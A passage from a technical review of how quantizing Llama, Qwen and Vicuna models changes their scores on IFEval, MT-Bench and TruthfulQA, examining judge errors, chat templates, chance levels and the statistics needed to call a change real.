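One standard error is a weak test, and the standard error of the change is a better measure. Dutta and colleagues found that written answers flip often on GSM8K. If 20% of IFEval outcomes flipped, the change would have a standard error of 1.9 points, and a drop would have to exceed 3.8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Six drops are larger than that: two for the 1B model at 4 bits, two for the AWQ and SmoothQuant versions of the 405B model, and two for GPTQ versions made with LLM Compressor, of the 8B model at 4 bits and the 70B model at 8 bits.

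### Worse at 8 bits than at 4

Rounding probably doesn't explain the 70B model's low scores with 8-bit GPTQ, since the steps at 8 bits are 17 times finer than at 4 bits over the same range of weights. The 8-bit version scored 66.66 on IFEval, while the 4-bit version from the same tool scored 72.71. On GPQA, the 8-bit version fell from 16.48 to 2.81, close to guessing, while the 4-bit version scored 14.04.

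The calibration text can't easily explain this, since the 8-bit version used 256 passages and the 4-bit version used 512, all of the same length and from the same collection. The tool didn't always fail at 8 bits, since the 8-bit version of the 8B model lost nothing on IFEval even though it was calibrated on random tokens. On MATH, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the 8-bit version of the 70B model beat the 4-bit one, as expected. The most likely cause is a fault in the software or the test settings. Lee and colleagues instead describe the 4-bit version's higher average as a "reverse trend for larger models".

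Most of their other scores for the 70B model changed little. With FP8, no score on either leaderboard moved by more than half a point. With 4-bit AWQ, IFEval fell by 0.33 points, HellaSwag by 0.56 and MMLU by 0.97, while GSM8K rose by 2.13.

### Broad damage in the 1B model

Quantizing the 1B model to 4 bits lowered its scores on nearly every test. With GPTQ, it lost 25.32 points on GSM8K, 16.48 on HellaSwag, 16.01 on IFEval and 5.24 on MMLU. Because these tests have different chance levels, the table also shows what share of the baseline's margin above chance each version lost. The IFEval figure assumes a chance score of zero, so it slightly understates the loss.

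| Test | Baseline | GPTQ, 4-bit | Margin lost (%) | AWQ, 4-bit | Margin lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.36 | 8.04 | 76 | 17.97 | 46 |
| HellaSwag | 59.62 | 43.14 | 48 | 53.82 | 17 |
| IFEval | 41.61 | 25.60 | 38 | 31.21 | 25 |
| MMLU | 45.44 | 40.20 | 26 | 40.51 | 24 |

Mathematics suffered most with both methods. Instruction following was not unusually fragile here. With GPTQ, it lost a smaller share than HellaSwag.

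MMLU would have been a poor guide to which version was better, because the two are only 0.3 points apart on it, while AWQ leads by 10 or 11 points on HellaSwag and GSM8K and by almost 6 on IFEval. Both used the same calibration text, so the difference must come from the methods or the tools. The 8-bit versions of this model, made with FP8 or SmoothQuant, stayed within two points of the baseline on all four tests. The 3B model also lost little at 4 bits. Its largest drop was 4.32 points, on GSM8K.

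### Whether instruction following is especially fragile

Lee and colleagues found that a large model at 4 bits usually beats a smaller one at 16 bits, except in following instructions and avoiding false answers. For example, on the instruction-following test IFEval, Llama 2 13B scored about 33 at 4 bits, while the uncompressed 7B model scored 35.31. Llama 3.1 405B with 4-bit GPTQ scored 72.90, while the uncompressed 70B model scored 75.48.

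However, the larger models had almost no lead on IFEval before compression. The 13B model scored 2.1 points higher than the 7B, and the 405B scored 0.7 points higher than the 70B. On MMLU-Pro, the 405B led the 70B by 12 points. Even if compression harms both abilities equally, a three-point loss therefore puts the 405B behind the 70B on IFEval but leaves it far ahead on MMLU-Pro. The gaps of two or three points are also small enough to be chance.

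Better evidence comes from looking at all the 4-bit Llama models together. Lee and colleagues tested 20 such versions of nine models, from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3. IFEval fell in 19 of them. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024, which gained 0.58 points with AWQ but lost 3.32 with GPTQ. These are the median losses across the 20 versions:

| Test | Type of scoring | Median loss (points) |
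|---|---|---|
| IFEval | free generation | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | free generation | 2.6 |
| MMLU | fixed text | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | fixed text | 0.8 |

Most of the individual IFEval drops could be noise, but 19 drops out of 20 are unlikely to be, even though versions of the same model share a baseline. So 4-bit quantization in these tests probably made the Llama models somewhat worse at following instructions. But the loss on GSM8K was almost as large, which suggests that the models got worse at writing long answers in general. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model family, since four of six 4-bit versions of Vicuna and Google's Gemma models scored higher on IFEval than their baselines.

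### Better settings and smaller losses

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, challenged an early version of Lee and colleagues' paper. They objected that it had no 16-bit baseline for the 405B model and that poorly chosen settings had made some methods look worse than they are. Their own IFEval scores for the same Llama 3.1 models hardly moved:

| Model | 16-bit baseline | FP8 | 8-bit weights and activations | GPTQ, 4-bit |
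|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4 | 87.6 | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 87.7 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 88.0 |

The largest drop is 1.5 points, less than one standard error. At 4 bits, the 8B model lost a similar 1.4 points on MMLU, where a loss of that size is easier to distinguish from noise. It lost nothing on GSM8K.

#### Chat templates

The baselines differ far more than the compressed versions do. Kurtić and colleagues measured 77.8 for the uncompressed 8B model, and Lee and colleagues measured 50.09 for the same model on the same test. Compression can't explain this gap of about 28 points, which is roughly the size of the AWQ drop in the 405B model.

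A likely cause is the chat template, which marks where the user's request ends and the model's answer should begin. Without it, the model may continue the request instead of answering it. Hugging Face's table shows whether each model was tested with a template. Lee and colleagues list their random seeds, decoding settings and software versions, but not whether they used a template. Their uncompressed 8B model also scored lower on IFEval than the 3B model, which suggests that something in the set-up lowered its score.

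If all of a model's versions ran without a template, comparing them would still be fair, but the scores would reflect how well they handle an unfamiliar format as well as how well they follow instructions. If only one version ran without it, that alone could make its score collapse, which is another possible explanation for the AWQ result. A missing template would lower GSM8K and MATH scores less, because those prompts include solved examples that show the model what to write.

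#### Tuning

Kurtić and colleagues also chose the quantization settings more carefully. For 4-bit GPTQ, they picked each scale to minimize the squared rounding error instead of covering the full range of weights. This clips a few extreme weights but makes the steps finer for the rest. Their calibration text came from OpenPlatypus, a question-and-answer dataset that Lee and colleagues also used for their LLM Compressor versions. The 8B model lost 1.5 points on IFEval with Kurtić and colleagues' settings and 5.28 with Lee and colleagues', although the difference in prompts may explain part of the gap.

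With 8-bit weights and activations, they found that the 405B model scored 87.1 on MMLU, against a baseline of 87.4, and 58.4 on MMLU-Pro, against 59.7. Rounding the activations of such a large model to 8 bits doesn't have to damage it much. But they used GPTQ without SmoothQuant on the 405B model and added SmoothQuant only for the 70B model. Their result shows that Lee and colleagues' 8-bit version could have been better, but it doesn't show that SmoothQuant works on the 405B model.

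Some losses remained even with good settings. In tests of small reasoning models, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model kept only 93.5% of its average score at 4 bits, while models with 7 billion weights or more kept at least 97%. A model can also keep its IFEval score but get worse at other kinds of writing, such as code. The 8B model with AWQ scored 78.25 on IFEval, slightly above its baseline, but fell from 67.3 to 63.0 on the HumanEval programming test and from 68.1 to 62.8 on MBPP. The compressed 8B models also worded their answers differently from the baseline, with an average word overlap of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

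#### Red Hat's interest

Red Hat published a more general account of this work in October 2024, based on over half a million evaluations. Red Hat attributed complaints about quantized models to overly sensitive tests, models that react strongly to the chat template's format, and poor tuning of the quantization methods. The article doesn't test these causes separately, so it can't show how much each contributes. Four of the paper's five authors wrote the article, so it isn't independent support for the paper.

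Red Hat sells software for running AI models, and the article promotes compressed models its team made, so the company gains if customers believe that quantization is harmless. It still advertises quantization that way. In *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization*, Fayyaz (2026) promises the "same accuracy" for Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights and activations. Lee and colleagues, who work at two Korean research institutes and the company Neubla, found much the same for that model, with averages on both leaderboards within 0.6 points of the baseline.

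The two teams disagree most about the 405B model, but Kurtić and colleagues tested AWQ only on the 8B and 70B models, where IFEval scores rose by 0.4 and 0.2 points. Their results make a 28.66-point drop at 405B look implausible but don't rule it out.

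## Chat scores that rise after quantization

IFEval's program checks only whether an answer obeys its instructions. When an AI judge grades whole answers, a compressed model sometimes scores higher than the original. Most of these gains are small and could be chance, because the tests have few questions. Others come from the judge's mistakes or from what it rewards, such as short answers. In one case the compressed model may have written better answers, because its makers had trained it further.

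### A 3-bit Vicuna level with the original

Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, found that a model is far more sensitive to rounding in a small share of its weights than in the rest. Their method, CherryQ, keeps one weight in 256 at 16 bits and stores the others in as few as 2 bits. It then trains both kinds of weight in the compressed model, so it is quantization-aware training rather than post-training quantization.

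They tried it at 3 bits on Vicuna-1.5, a chat model with 7 or 13 billion weights. GPT-4 compared the 3-bit and 16-bit models' answers to 80 questions. It judged each pair in both orders, for 160 verdicts in total, because a judge can favour an answer for its position. The table shows the 3-bit model's wins and losses and the change in MMLU score. "Training only" means the same training without the protected weights.

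| 3-bit version | Wins | Ties | Losses | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, CherryQ | 61 | 47 | 52 | −3.0 |
| 7B, training only | 54 | 35 | 71 | −3.5 |
| 7B, GPTQ | 40 | 34 | 86 | −4.2 |
| 13B, CherryQ | 64 | 36 | 60 | −2.4 |
| 13B, training only | 64 | 33 | 63 | −3.4 |
| 13B, GPTQ | 24 | 37 | 99 | −5.0 |

CherryQ leads by 9 verdicts on the smaller model and by 4 on the larger. If all verdicts were independent, the difference between wins and losses would have a standard error of about √(wins + losses), or 10.6 for the 7B model. But GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and if it always reached the same verdict in both, the standard error would be 15. The lead of 9 could easily be due to chance unless GPT-4 very often reversed its verdict when the order changed. GPTQ's deficits of 46 and 75 are about three and five standard errors, even if the verdicts in the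 two orders always matched.

Cui and Wang hold that a quantized model cannot surpass its original, so they take the 3-bit model's higher chat score as a sign that the two are close in quality. The MMLU scores support their view that the 3-bit model is no better. It lost 3 points on 14,000 questions, a drop of many standard errors, so it did lose knowledge.

The argument is weaker because the 3-bit model didn't only have its weights rounded. It was also trained for two passes on 20,000 conversations from ShareGPT, the collection Vicuna was originally trained on, and the 16-bit model did not get this extra training. The training may have improved the wording of the answers while rounding removed some of the model's knowledge. That would explain why training without protected weights also won about as often as it lost on the 13B model (64 wins, 63 losses), and why GPTQ did so much worse in chat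 on the 7B model despite trailing CherryQ by only 1.2 points on MMLU. Training the 16-bit model on the same conversations would have tested this.

### MT-Bench in twelve models

Lee and colleagues used post-training quantization throughout, so extra training can't explain their gains. They ran MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge on 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions of all twelve of their models. They report that coding and science suffered most, while reasoning rose by about one point. Their main text illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B. The category scores in their appendix allow a comparison with the full set:

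| Category | Average change, three models | Average change, all twelve | Versions that rose | Versions that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +0.62 | +0.27 | 16 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Science | −0.18 | −0.06 | 9 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Humanities | −0.07 | −0.30 | 4 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Coding | −0.44 | −0.48 | 4 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

Only the coding result is well supported. The average rise in reasoning is much less than one point, and all three Llama 2 models got worse at it. The loss in science among the three illustrated models comes almost entirely from Llama 3.2 3B with GPTQ, which fell by a full point. Lee and colleagues also say that losses were more noticeable in the second turn of a conversation. With GPTQ, the average loss was 0.22 in the first turn and 0.29 in the second, which is hardly a difference, and with AWQ the second turn didn't get worse.

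### Short answers and wrong verdicts

Lee and colleagues read the reasoning answers and found that the quantized models often gave shorter answers than the originals, and that GPT-4 tended to grade concise answers higher. In coding, GPT-4 often gave lower grades to programs with fewer examples or comments. A model that writes less could therefore score higher in reasoning and lower in coding without its ability in either changing. This explanation is only partial, since some quantized models wrote too much in science, and the paper doesn't report answer lengths.

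A few answers can account for most of such a change. The largest gain was in reasoning, where Llama 3.2 3B rose from 3.90 to 5.55 with AWQ. That score is an average of 20 grades, so the grades rose by 33 points in total. Two questions account for 28 of those points, and the appendix prints both with their grades.

One prompt describes a red house, a greenhouse and a pink place, then asks where the White House is. The baseline correctly named Washington but added that the red house was probably the White House. It scored 6 on this question and 2 on the follow-up. The AWQ version gave short, correct answers and scored 10 on both. Lee and colleagues attribute the baseline's lower scores to needless explanation, but the extra text also contained a false statement, which a judge should penalize. Shorter answers may score higher partly because they contain fewer statements that could be wrong.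 The GPTQ version repeated one phrase 11 times and scored 1 on both turns.

The other question says that David has three sisters, each with one brother, and asks how many brothers David has. The answer is none. The baseline said three and the AWQ version said one, but GPT-4 scored the baseline 2 and the AWQ version 10, even though it was given the correct answer. The same thing happened in the follow-up. If the AWQ version's two wrong answers had also scored 2, its gain in reasoning would have been 0.85 points instead of 1.65.

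GPT-4 also scored a correct answer too low. On the question about a satellite that slows down, the GPTQ version of the same model gave the reference answer, but GPT-4 argued that the radius and period decrease instead of increasing and gave the answer a 2.

Human judgments of these answers aren't much more consistent. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports on a set of MT-Bench judgments by 65 annotators, who were unanimous on 16.6% of the answers. Pairs of annotators agreed 53% of the time, counting every judgment. The original MT-Bench paper found 81% agreement among experts, but it left out ties. Scoring by program can go wrong too. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for finding the final number in an uncompressed model's answers to GSM8K, and the model's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

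#### No room at the top

Before compression, Llama 3.3 70B scored a perfect 10.00 in humanities, and Llama 3.1 405B did the same in extraction. Compression can't raise these scores, and Lee and colleagues found it hard to see a difference in quality between answers graded 9 and 10. A low score has more room to rise. Llama 3.2 1B started at 2.40 in reasoning and gained about a point with either GPTQ or AWQ, but it started at 8.50 in humanities and lost 1.45 points with GPTQ and 0.50 with AWQ. Random changes to its answers could produce both results. A low starting score doesn't guarantee a gain, though, since the same model started at only 3.80 in mathematics and its score still fell.

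### The sampling error of an MT-Bench score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions its makers could have asked. If the scores on n questions have a standard deviation of s, then:

standard error of the average = s / √n

Papers rarely publish s for MT-Bench, so it takes an assumption. The eight category averages of the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B range from 4.60 in reasoning to 9.95 in humanities, and have a standard deviation of about 1.7 by themselves. Suppose that grades within a category also vary by 2 points, more in reasoning and less in humanities. The overall standard deviation is then √(1.7² + 2²), or 2.6, which gives these standard errors:

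all 80 questions: 2.6 / √80 = 0.29

one category of ten questions: 2 / √10 = 0.63

The 160 grades aren't 160 independent questions, because the second turn builds on the first. Random variation between runs adds to the error. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) calculates the total error for a reasoning test with 37 questions, where the choice of questions contributes 0.15 and the variation in a single run contributes 0.08. The total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.17.

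The difference between two independent MT-Bench averages would have a standard error of 0.41 points. Lee and colleagues tested 24 quantized versions, and 19 scored within 0.3 points of their baselines. Other small tests also have trouble separating models with similar scores. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) estimates that two models have to be about 6.6 percentage points apart for 50 randomly chosen MMLU-Pro questions to rank them reliably, and 4.4 points apart for 100. MT-Bench can still detect a collapse like that of the 3-bit Llama 3.1 8B.

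### Comparing the same questions

The figure of 0.41 is too pessimistic for a model and its compressed copy, because both answer the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out when one grade is subtracted from the other. With r for the correlation between the two sets of grades, and the same standard error for both averages, the formula that Miller gives becomes:

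standard error of the difference = standard error of one average × √(2 × (1 − r))

The standard error of the change in a model's MT-Bench average is 0.41 if r, the correlation between the original and quantized versions' scores on the same questions, is 0. It falls to 0.22 if r is 0.7 and 0.13 if r is 0.9. The results for the twelve AWQ versions suggest that the true value is near the lower end, because their changes in average score have a standard deviation of only 0.14, which includes any real differences in how well AWQ worked on each model. A change in one model's average therefore needs to be about 0.3 points to be distinguishable from chance. For reasoning alone, the 24 changes have a standard deviation of 0.64, so a one-point rise in a single model could easily be chance.

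Combining results across the twelve models helps more. GPTQ lowered the average score of every model, by a mean of 0.25 points, which is nearly five standard errors. AWQ lowered the average score of six models and raised it for the other six, and the mean loss of 0.06 points is indistinguishable from zero. The coding loss is also clear, at about five standard errors, while the rise in reasoning is less than two standard errors. However, all twelve models answered the same ten coding questions, so a different ten might give another result.

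Another way to reduce noise is to have the model answer each question several times and average the grades, as Miller recommends. This reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but not the variation due to which questions were chosen. Judging an MT-Bench run cost about $4 to $7 in 2025, so a handful of runs each for a model and its compressed copy would have cost less than $100 to judge.

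#### A test for right and wrong answers

For benchmarks with right and wrong answers, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) counts only the answers that changed from right to wrong (b) and from wrong to right (c) after compression. If compression did no net harm, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test calculates the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses.

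They applied it to six tests with 25,282 questions. Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.73 points with 4-bit weights, about eight standard errors. Storing the model's intermediate results for earlier text in 8 bits lowered its score by 0.79 points, a loss that would arise by chance only about twice in 100,000 tries. Treating the scores before and after compression as independent would typically overstate the error by a factor of about 2.2, which could hide a 0.79-point loss.

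Kübler and colleagues also report that even a 0.3% drop can be confidently called real, but the evidence for that is weaker. It comes from Llama 3.3 70B, for which they left out the mathematics test. Combining the other five tests in three ways gave probabilities of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. They flag a model if any of the three is below 5%, which can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%.

When they ran the uncompressed 8B model a second time, 1.3% of the scores also flipped. Changing the hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%, even though the model always chose the most probable token. Computers round 16-bit sums differently depending on the order of the additions, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. A few flips, or a few changed grades on MT-Bench, can therefore occur without compression.

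A significant loss can also come from something other than rounding. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B lost 39 points, apparently because of a bug in vLLM, the program that ran it. The loss was much smaller in a spot check with other software.

For grades from 1 to 10, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test. Usually, a program randomly chooses whether to swap the two models' grades on each question, then recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. If few of the shuffled differences are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

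### Showing that two models are equal

When a test finds no significant difference, the models may be equally good, or the test may be too small to detect a difference. For the 7B CherryQ model, the cautious standard error of 15 gives a 95% range from about 20 more losses than wins to 38 more wins than losses. The 80 questions therefore don't show that the 3-bit model is better, or even that it is as good.

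To show equality, researchers have to say in advance how large a difference they would accept, and then test whether the real difference is smaller. With m for that margin and s for the standard deviation of the difference on one question, Singh gives the number of questions needed as:

n = (2.49 × s / m)²

The factor 2.49 corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring two models equal and an 80% chance of declaring them equal when they are. On tests that score each answer as right or wrong, s is the square root of the flip rate. With the flip rates typical of compressed models, a margin of two percentage points requires 2,164 questions on MMLU and 800 on IFEval. MMLU has enough questions, but IFEval has only 541.

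The scatter of 0.14 among the AWQ versions' MT-Bench scores corresponds to an s of about 1.25 points per question. MT-Bench has 80 questions, but showing that a compressed model is within 0.2 points of its baseline would take about 240, and showing that it is within 0.1 points would take about 970.

Hardly anyone makes this calculation. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, drawn from papers, model descriptions and company documentation. None came with a margin set beforehand or with published individual answers to support it, so readers can't check the claims, though they may be true.

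### Why perplexity detects smaller changes

Perplexity comparisons are also paired, but with far more pairs. On WikiText-2, both models predict the same hundreds of thousands of tokens. Measuring perplexity involves no random sampling or judge, so neither adds noise.

The 4-bit bitsandbytes version of Llama 2 13B shows how precisely a change in perplexity can be measured. Its KL divergence from the baseline was about 0.03. When the changes are small, the variance of the change in a token's log-probability is roughly twice the KL divergence, so the standard deviation is about 0.24. Over 300,000 independent tokens, the average change would have a standard error of 0.0004. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, and Miller found that similar grouping on one reading test made the true standard error three times as large as a calculation assuming independence would give. Even if it were five times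 as large here, the measured rise in log-perplexity of 0.032 would be about 15 standard errors.

On MT-Bench, the chat version of the same model in the same 4-bit format scored 0.29 points higher than its baseline. The rise in perplexity is much better evidence that rounding made the model worse at predicting text. But it corresponds to a drop of about 3% in the probability of an average token, and a user can't tell from that whether the answers will be shorter, contain more mistakes or read the same as before.

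## TruthfulQA scores in damaged models

Scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA can stay level or rise even when compression badly damages a model. MT-Bench scores can also rise after compression because of what the judge rewards, but this version of TruthfulQA has no judge. In two small Qwen3 models, compression to about 2 bits reduced MMLU to chance level but raised MC2, the share of probability the model gives to true answers, by 2 to 4 points. One reason is that, before compression, both models had a lower MC2 score than a model with no knowledge would get.

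### Misconceptions and model size

Lin, Hilton and Evans designed TruthfulQA to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. A model can only repeat a misconception it has learned. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version, with 350 million weights, answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest, with 175 billion, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

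The share of truthful written answers fell from 37.0% in the smallest GPT-3 to 20.4% in the largest. In the other three model families tested, the largest model was also less truthful than the smallest. To check that odd wording wasn't the cause, TruthfulQA also tested questions with one to three words changed so that the misconceptions no longer applied. Larger models did better on these edited questions. For example, GPT-3 wrongly gave China as the origin of fortune cookies, but correctly gave the United States as the origin of chocolate chip cookies.

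Many of the small models' answers were true because they contained so little information, not because the models had more knowledge. Only 14.2% of the smallest GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 18.2% of the largest's.

Compression that weakened a model's memory of misconceptions could therefore raise its score without adding any knowledge. This is less likely in newer models, because the trend with size later reversed and larger models now tend to score higher. In Lee and colleagues' tests, for example, 16-bit MC2 scores rise from 43.8% for Llama 3.2 1B to 65.4% for Llama 3.1 405B. When a model already favours true answers, forgetting has more room to lower its score.

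### MC2 when probabilities even out

Suppose a question has three true and three false answers, and a model strongly favours one popular falsehood. In the table, the uniform model gives all six answers the same probability, and the half-damaged model is the average of the other two:

| Answer | Original model (%) | Half-damaged model (%) | Uniform model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 1 | 10 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
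| True 2 | 5 | 10.8 | 16.7 |
| True 3 | 5 | 10.8 | 16.7 |
| False 1 (popular) | 60 | 38.3 | 16.7 |
| False 2 | 15 | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| False 3 | 5 | 10.8 | 16.7 |
| **MC2** | **20** | **35** | **50** |

The uniform model scores 30 points higher than the original, although it contains no information about the subject. The half-damaged model gains 15 points but still ranks the popular falsehood first, so its MC1 score on this question would stay at 0.

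If d is the fraction of the uniform model mixed in, then:

MC2 after damage = (1 − d) × MC2 before damage + d × (true answers / all answers)

This kind of damage moves MC2 towards the share of answers on the list that are true. If three of six answers are true, a model that put 80% of its probability on them would drop to 65% once damage had moved it halfway to 50%.

Real damage may not be this even. If a model gave all 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, each extra token would make an answer 100,000 times less probable. The model's MC2 score would then depend mostly on how often the shortest answer was true.

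### The chance level

*LoFiT* (2024) describes MC1 as a choice of one correct answer from four or five options. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which tested DeepMind's Gopher model, reports 2 to 13 options per question and a random-guessing score of 22.6%.

The MC2 chance level is the average share of true answers on the lists, so it depends partly on how many wordings of each answer the lists include. According to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), many of the reference answers are paraphrases of others, because their original purpose was to help grade written answers.

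A completely broken model gives a rough estimate of the chance level on MC2. In *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, Chen and colleagues used round-to-nearest to compress Qwen3-8B to about 2 bits. Its WikiText-2 perplexity rose to 20 billion and its MMLU score fell to 23%, but it scored 24.1% on MC1 and 47.3% on MC2. The standard error of a TruthfulQA score is at most 1.75 points, so the MC2 chance level for this kind of damage could be between about 44% and 51%. It may also differ for models with different tokenizers.

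Three of the nine uncompressed Llama models that Lee and colleagues tested (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B) scored below 47.3% on MC2. The broken Qwen3 would look better than these three if MC2 were the only measure.

TruthfulQA has since added a version with two options per question, which puts chance at 50%. The main reason was that many evaluators show a model all the options at once, so it can do well by picking the odd one out. The usual MC1 and MC2 procedures score each answer separately, which gives a model less opportunity to use this trick.

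### Qwen3 from 16 bits to 2

Chen and colleagues also compressed five Qwen3 models with HPTQ, a GPTQ variant that avoids clipping by letting weights round to any whole number of steps. It then stores the most common values in fewer bits. The TruthfulQA columns show MC1 followed by MC2, and the headings give the average bits per weight:

| Model | 16 bits | 4.125 bits | 3.125 bits | 2.125 bits | MMLU at 16 bits | MMLU at 2.125 bits |
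|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 27.17 / 42.80 | 26.19 / 41.56 | 25.34 / 41.95 | 23.99 / 46.39 | 40.34 | 24.58 |
| 1.7B | 29.50 / 45.88 | 28.76 / 45.17 | 29.62 / 46.13 | 28.15 / 48.25 | 55.44 | 23.87 |
| 4B | 37.33 / 54.83 | 36.72 / 54.46 | 35.25 / 53.83 | 31.70 / 50.67 | 68.38 | 40.83 |
| 8B | 36.35 / 54.50 | 35.01 / 53.36 | 36.11 / 54.73 | 31.09 / 49.01 | 73.02 | 52.99 |
| 14B | 40.76 / 58.62 | 40.51 / 58.28 | 39.90 / 58.33 | 36.84 / 54.93 | 77.10 | 64.31 |

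At 2.125 bits, MC2 rose in the two models that started below 47.3% and fell in the three that started above it, as the formula predicts. MC1 fell in all five, which also fits, because every baseline was above the MC1 chance level.

The MC2 gains are small compared with the possible error. If a model's scores on individual questions before and after compression had a correlation of 0.5, the change in MC2 would have a standard error of up to 1.75 points. The 0.6B model's gain of 3.6 points is about twice that, but the 1.7B model's gain of 2.4 could easily be due to chance. Even so, a user could not tell from either MC2 score that the model's MMLU score had fallen to the level of random guessing.

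Different ways of compressing Qwen3-8B show how poorly MC2 can rank damaged models. HRTN in this table is round-to-nearest with HPTQ's storage scheme:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | WikiText-2 perplexity | MMLU (%) | MC1 (%) | MC2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 9.73 | 73.02 | 36.35 | 54.50 |
| GPTQ, 3.125 bits | 12.77 | 65.80 | 36.11 | 55.21 |
| Round-to-nearest, 3.125 bits | 16.30 | 47.90 | 34.03 | 52.76 |
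| HPTQ, 2.125 bits | 13.97 | 52.99 | 31.09 | 49.01 |
| HRTN, 2.125 bits | 593.05 | 33.91 | 30.48 | 51.78 |

Round-to-nearest quantization at 3.125 bits lowered the model's MMLU score by 25 points but its MC2 score by less than 2. At 2.125 bits, the HRTN version has a perplexity of 593 and scores 19 points lower than the HPTQ version on MMLU, but almost 3 points higher on MC2. Perplexity would have been a much better guide to the damage than MC2.

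### Whether quantized Llama models struggle

Lee and colleagues name TruthfulQA, along with IFEval, as a test on which quantized models struggle. Their results are MC2 scores. The table gives the change in points for each compressed Llama model, with AutoGPTQ before LLM Compressor where GPTQ has two figures:

| Model | Baseline (%) | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | 8-bit versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
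| Llama 2 7B | 45.32 | −1.04 | −1.20 | – |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.95 | −0.31 | −2.21 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.76 | −0.01 | −1.63 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.03 | −2.16 | −0.43 / −3.58 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.85 | −0.17 | −0.48 / −1.11 | −0.91 to +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 65.42 | −1.17 | −0.62 | −0.63 to −0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.82 | −1.21 | −1.90 | −0.64 to −0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.79 | −0.76 | −0.27 | −0.07 to +0.19 |
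| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.90 | −0.08 | +0.35 | – |

(The paper prints the 3B baseline as 47.79, but the changes and the average it reports both imply 49.79.)

Only four of the 20 4-bit versions lost more than 1.75 points, the largest possible standard error of a single score. In a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.9, a drop of about 1.5 points would be significant, and five versions lost more than that. Most of the drops could therefore be chance, but 19 of the 20 versions lost points, so 4-bit quantization probably lowered these scores slightly.

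The median loss on TruthfulQA was 0.9 points, between those on HellaSwag (0.8) and MMLU (1.1), so it was not unusually large in points. The losses look worse as a share of the margin above chance. If the chance level on TruthfulQA is 47.3%, the LLM Compressor version of Llama 3.1 8B lost about half its margin there, but only 5% on MMLU. This gives some support to Lee and colleagues' claim, but it depends heavily on an uncertain chance level.

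Their main example is weaker. They suggest that quantization can harm a model's alignment, citing a 4-bit Llama 2 13B that scores lower on TruthfulQA than the uncompressed 7B model. But the 13B model was already 1.4 points behind before compression. In the other Llama generations they tested at several sizes, every 4-bit model beat the next smaller model at 16 bits.

MC2 can change little even when a model is badly damaged. With 4-bit GPTQ, the 1B model lost 16.48 points on HellaSwag but only 1.90 on TruthfulQA. Its TruthfulQA score started below the estimated chance level and fell further, whereas mixing in a uniform model would have raised it. The 0.6B Qwen3 model also lost 1.2 points at 4 bits before gaining at 2 bits. Both losses could be noise. Alternatively, moderate rounding may make true answers less probable before it does the same to common misconceptions, and the probabilities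 may even out only when the damage is severe.

### Truth and informativeness in written answers

When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA, evaluators grade informativeness as well as truth. "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model that always gave this reply would be 100% truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans also count "No" as a truthful answer to why veins appear blue, because it asserts nothing false. The smallest model they tested, with 60 million weights, was truthful on 58% of questions, the same as the best GPT-3 setup, but only 8% of its answers were both true and informative.

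Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, compressed the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o grade its answers. Their 2-bit versions use AQLM, which replaces small groups of weights with entries from learned lists, followed by further training of the compressed model. One version has a single list of 65,536 entries, and the other has two lists of 256:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | MC1 (%) | MC2 (%) | Truthful answers (%) | Informative answers (%) |
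|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 38.61 | 58.70 | 60.11 | 27.46 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 36.45 | 56.46 | 59.62 | 23.29 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 36.32 | 56.71 | 59.22 | 23.74 |
| AQLM, 2-bit, one list | 31.89 | 51.70 | 59.74 | 44.17 |
| AQLM, 2-bit, two lists | 30.63 | 49.53 | 56.21 | 29.11 |

The one-list version scored 7 points below the baseline on both multiple-choice measures, but it wrote as many truthful answers and far more informative ones. Fu and colleagues multiply the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative answers to get an overall score, which rose from 16.5% for the baseline to 26.4%.

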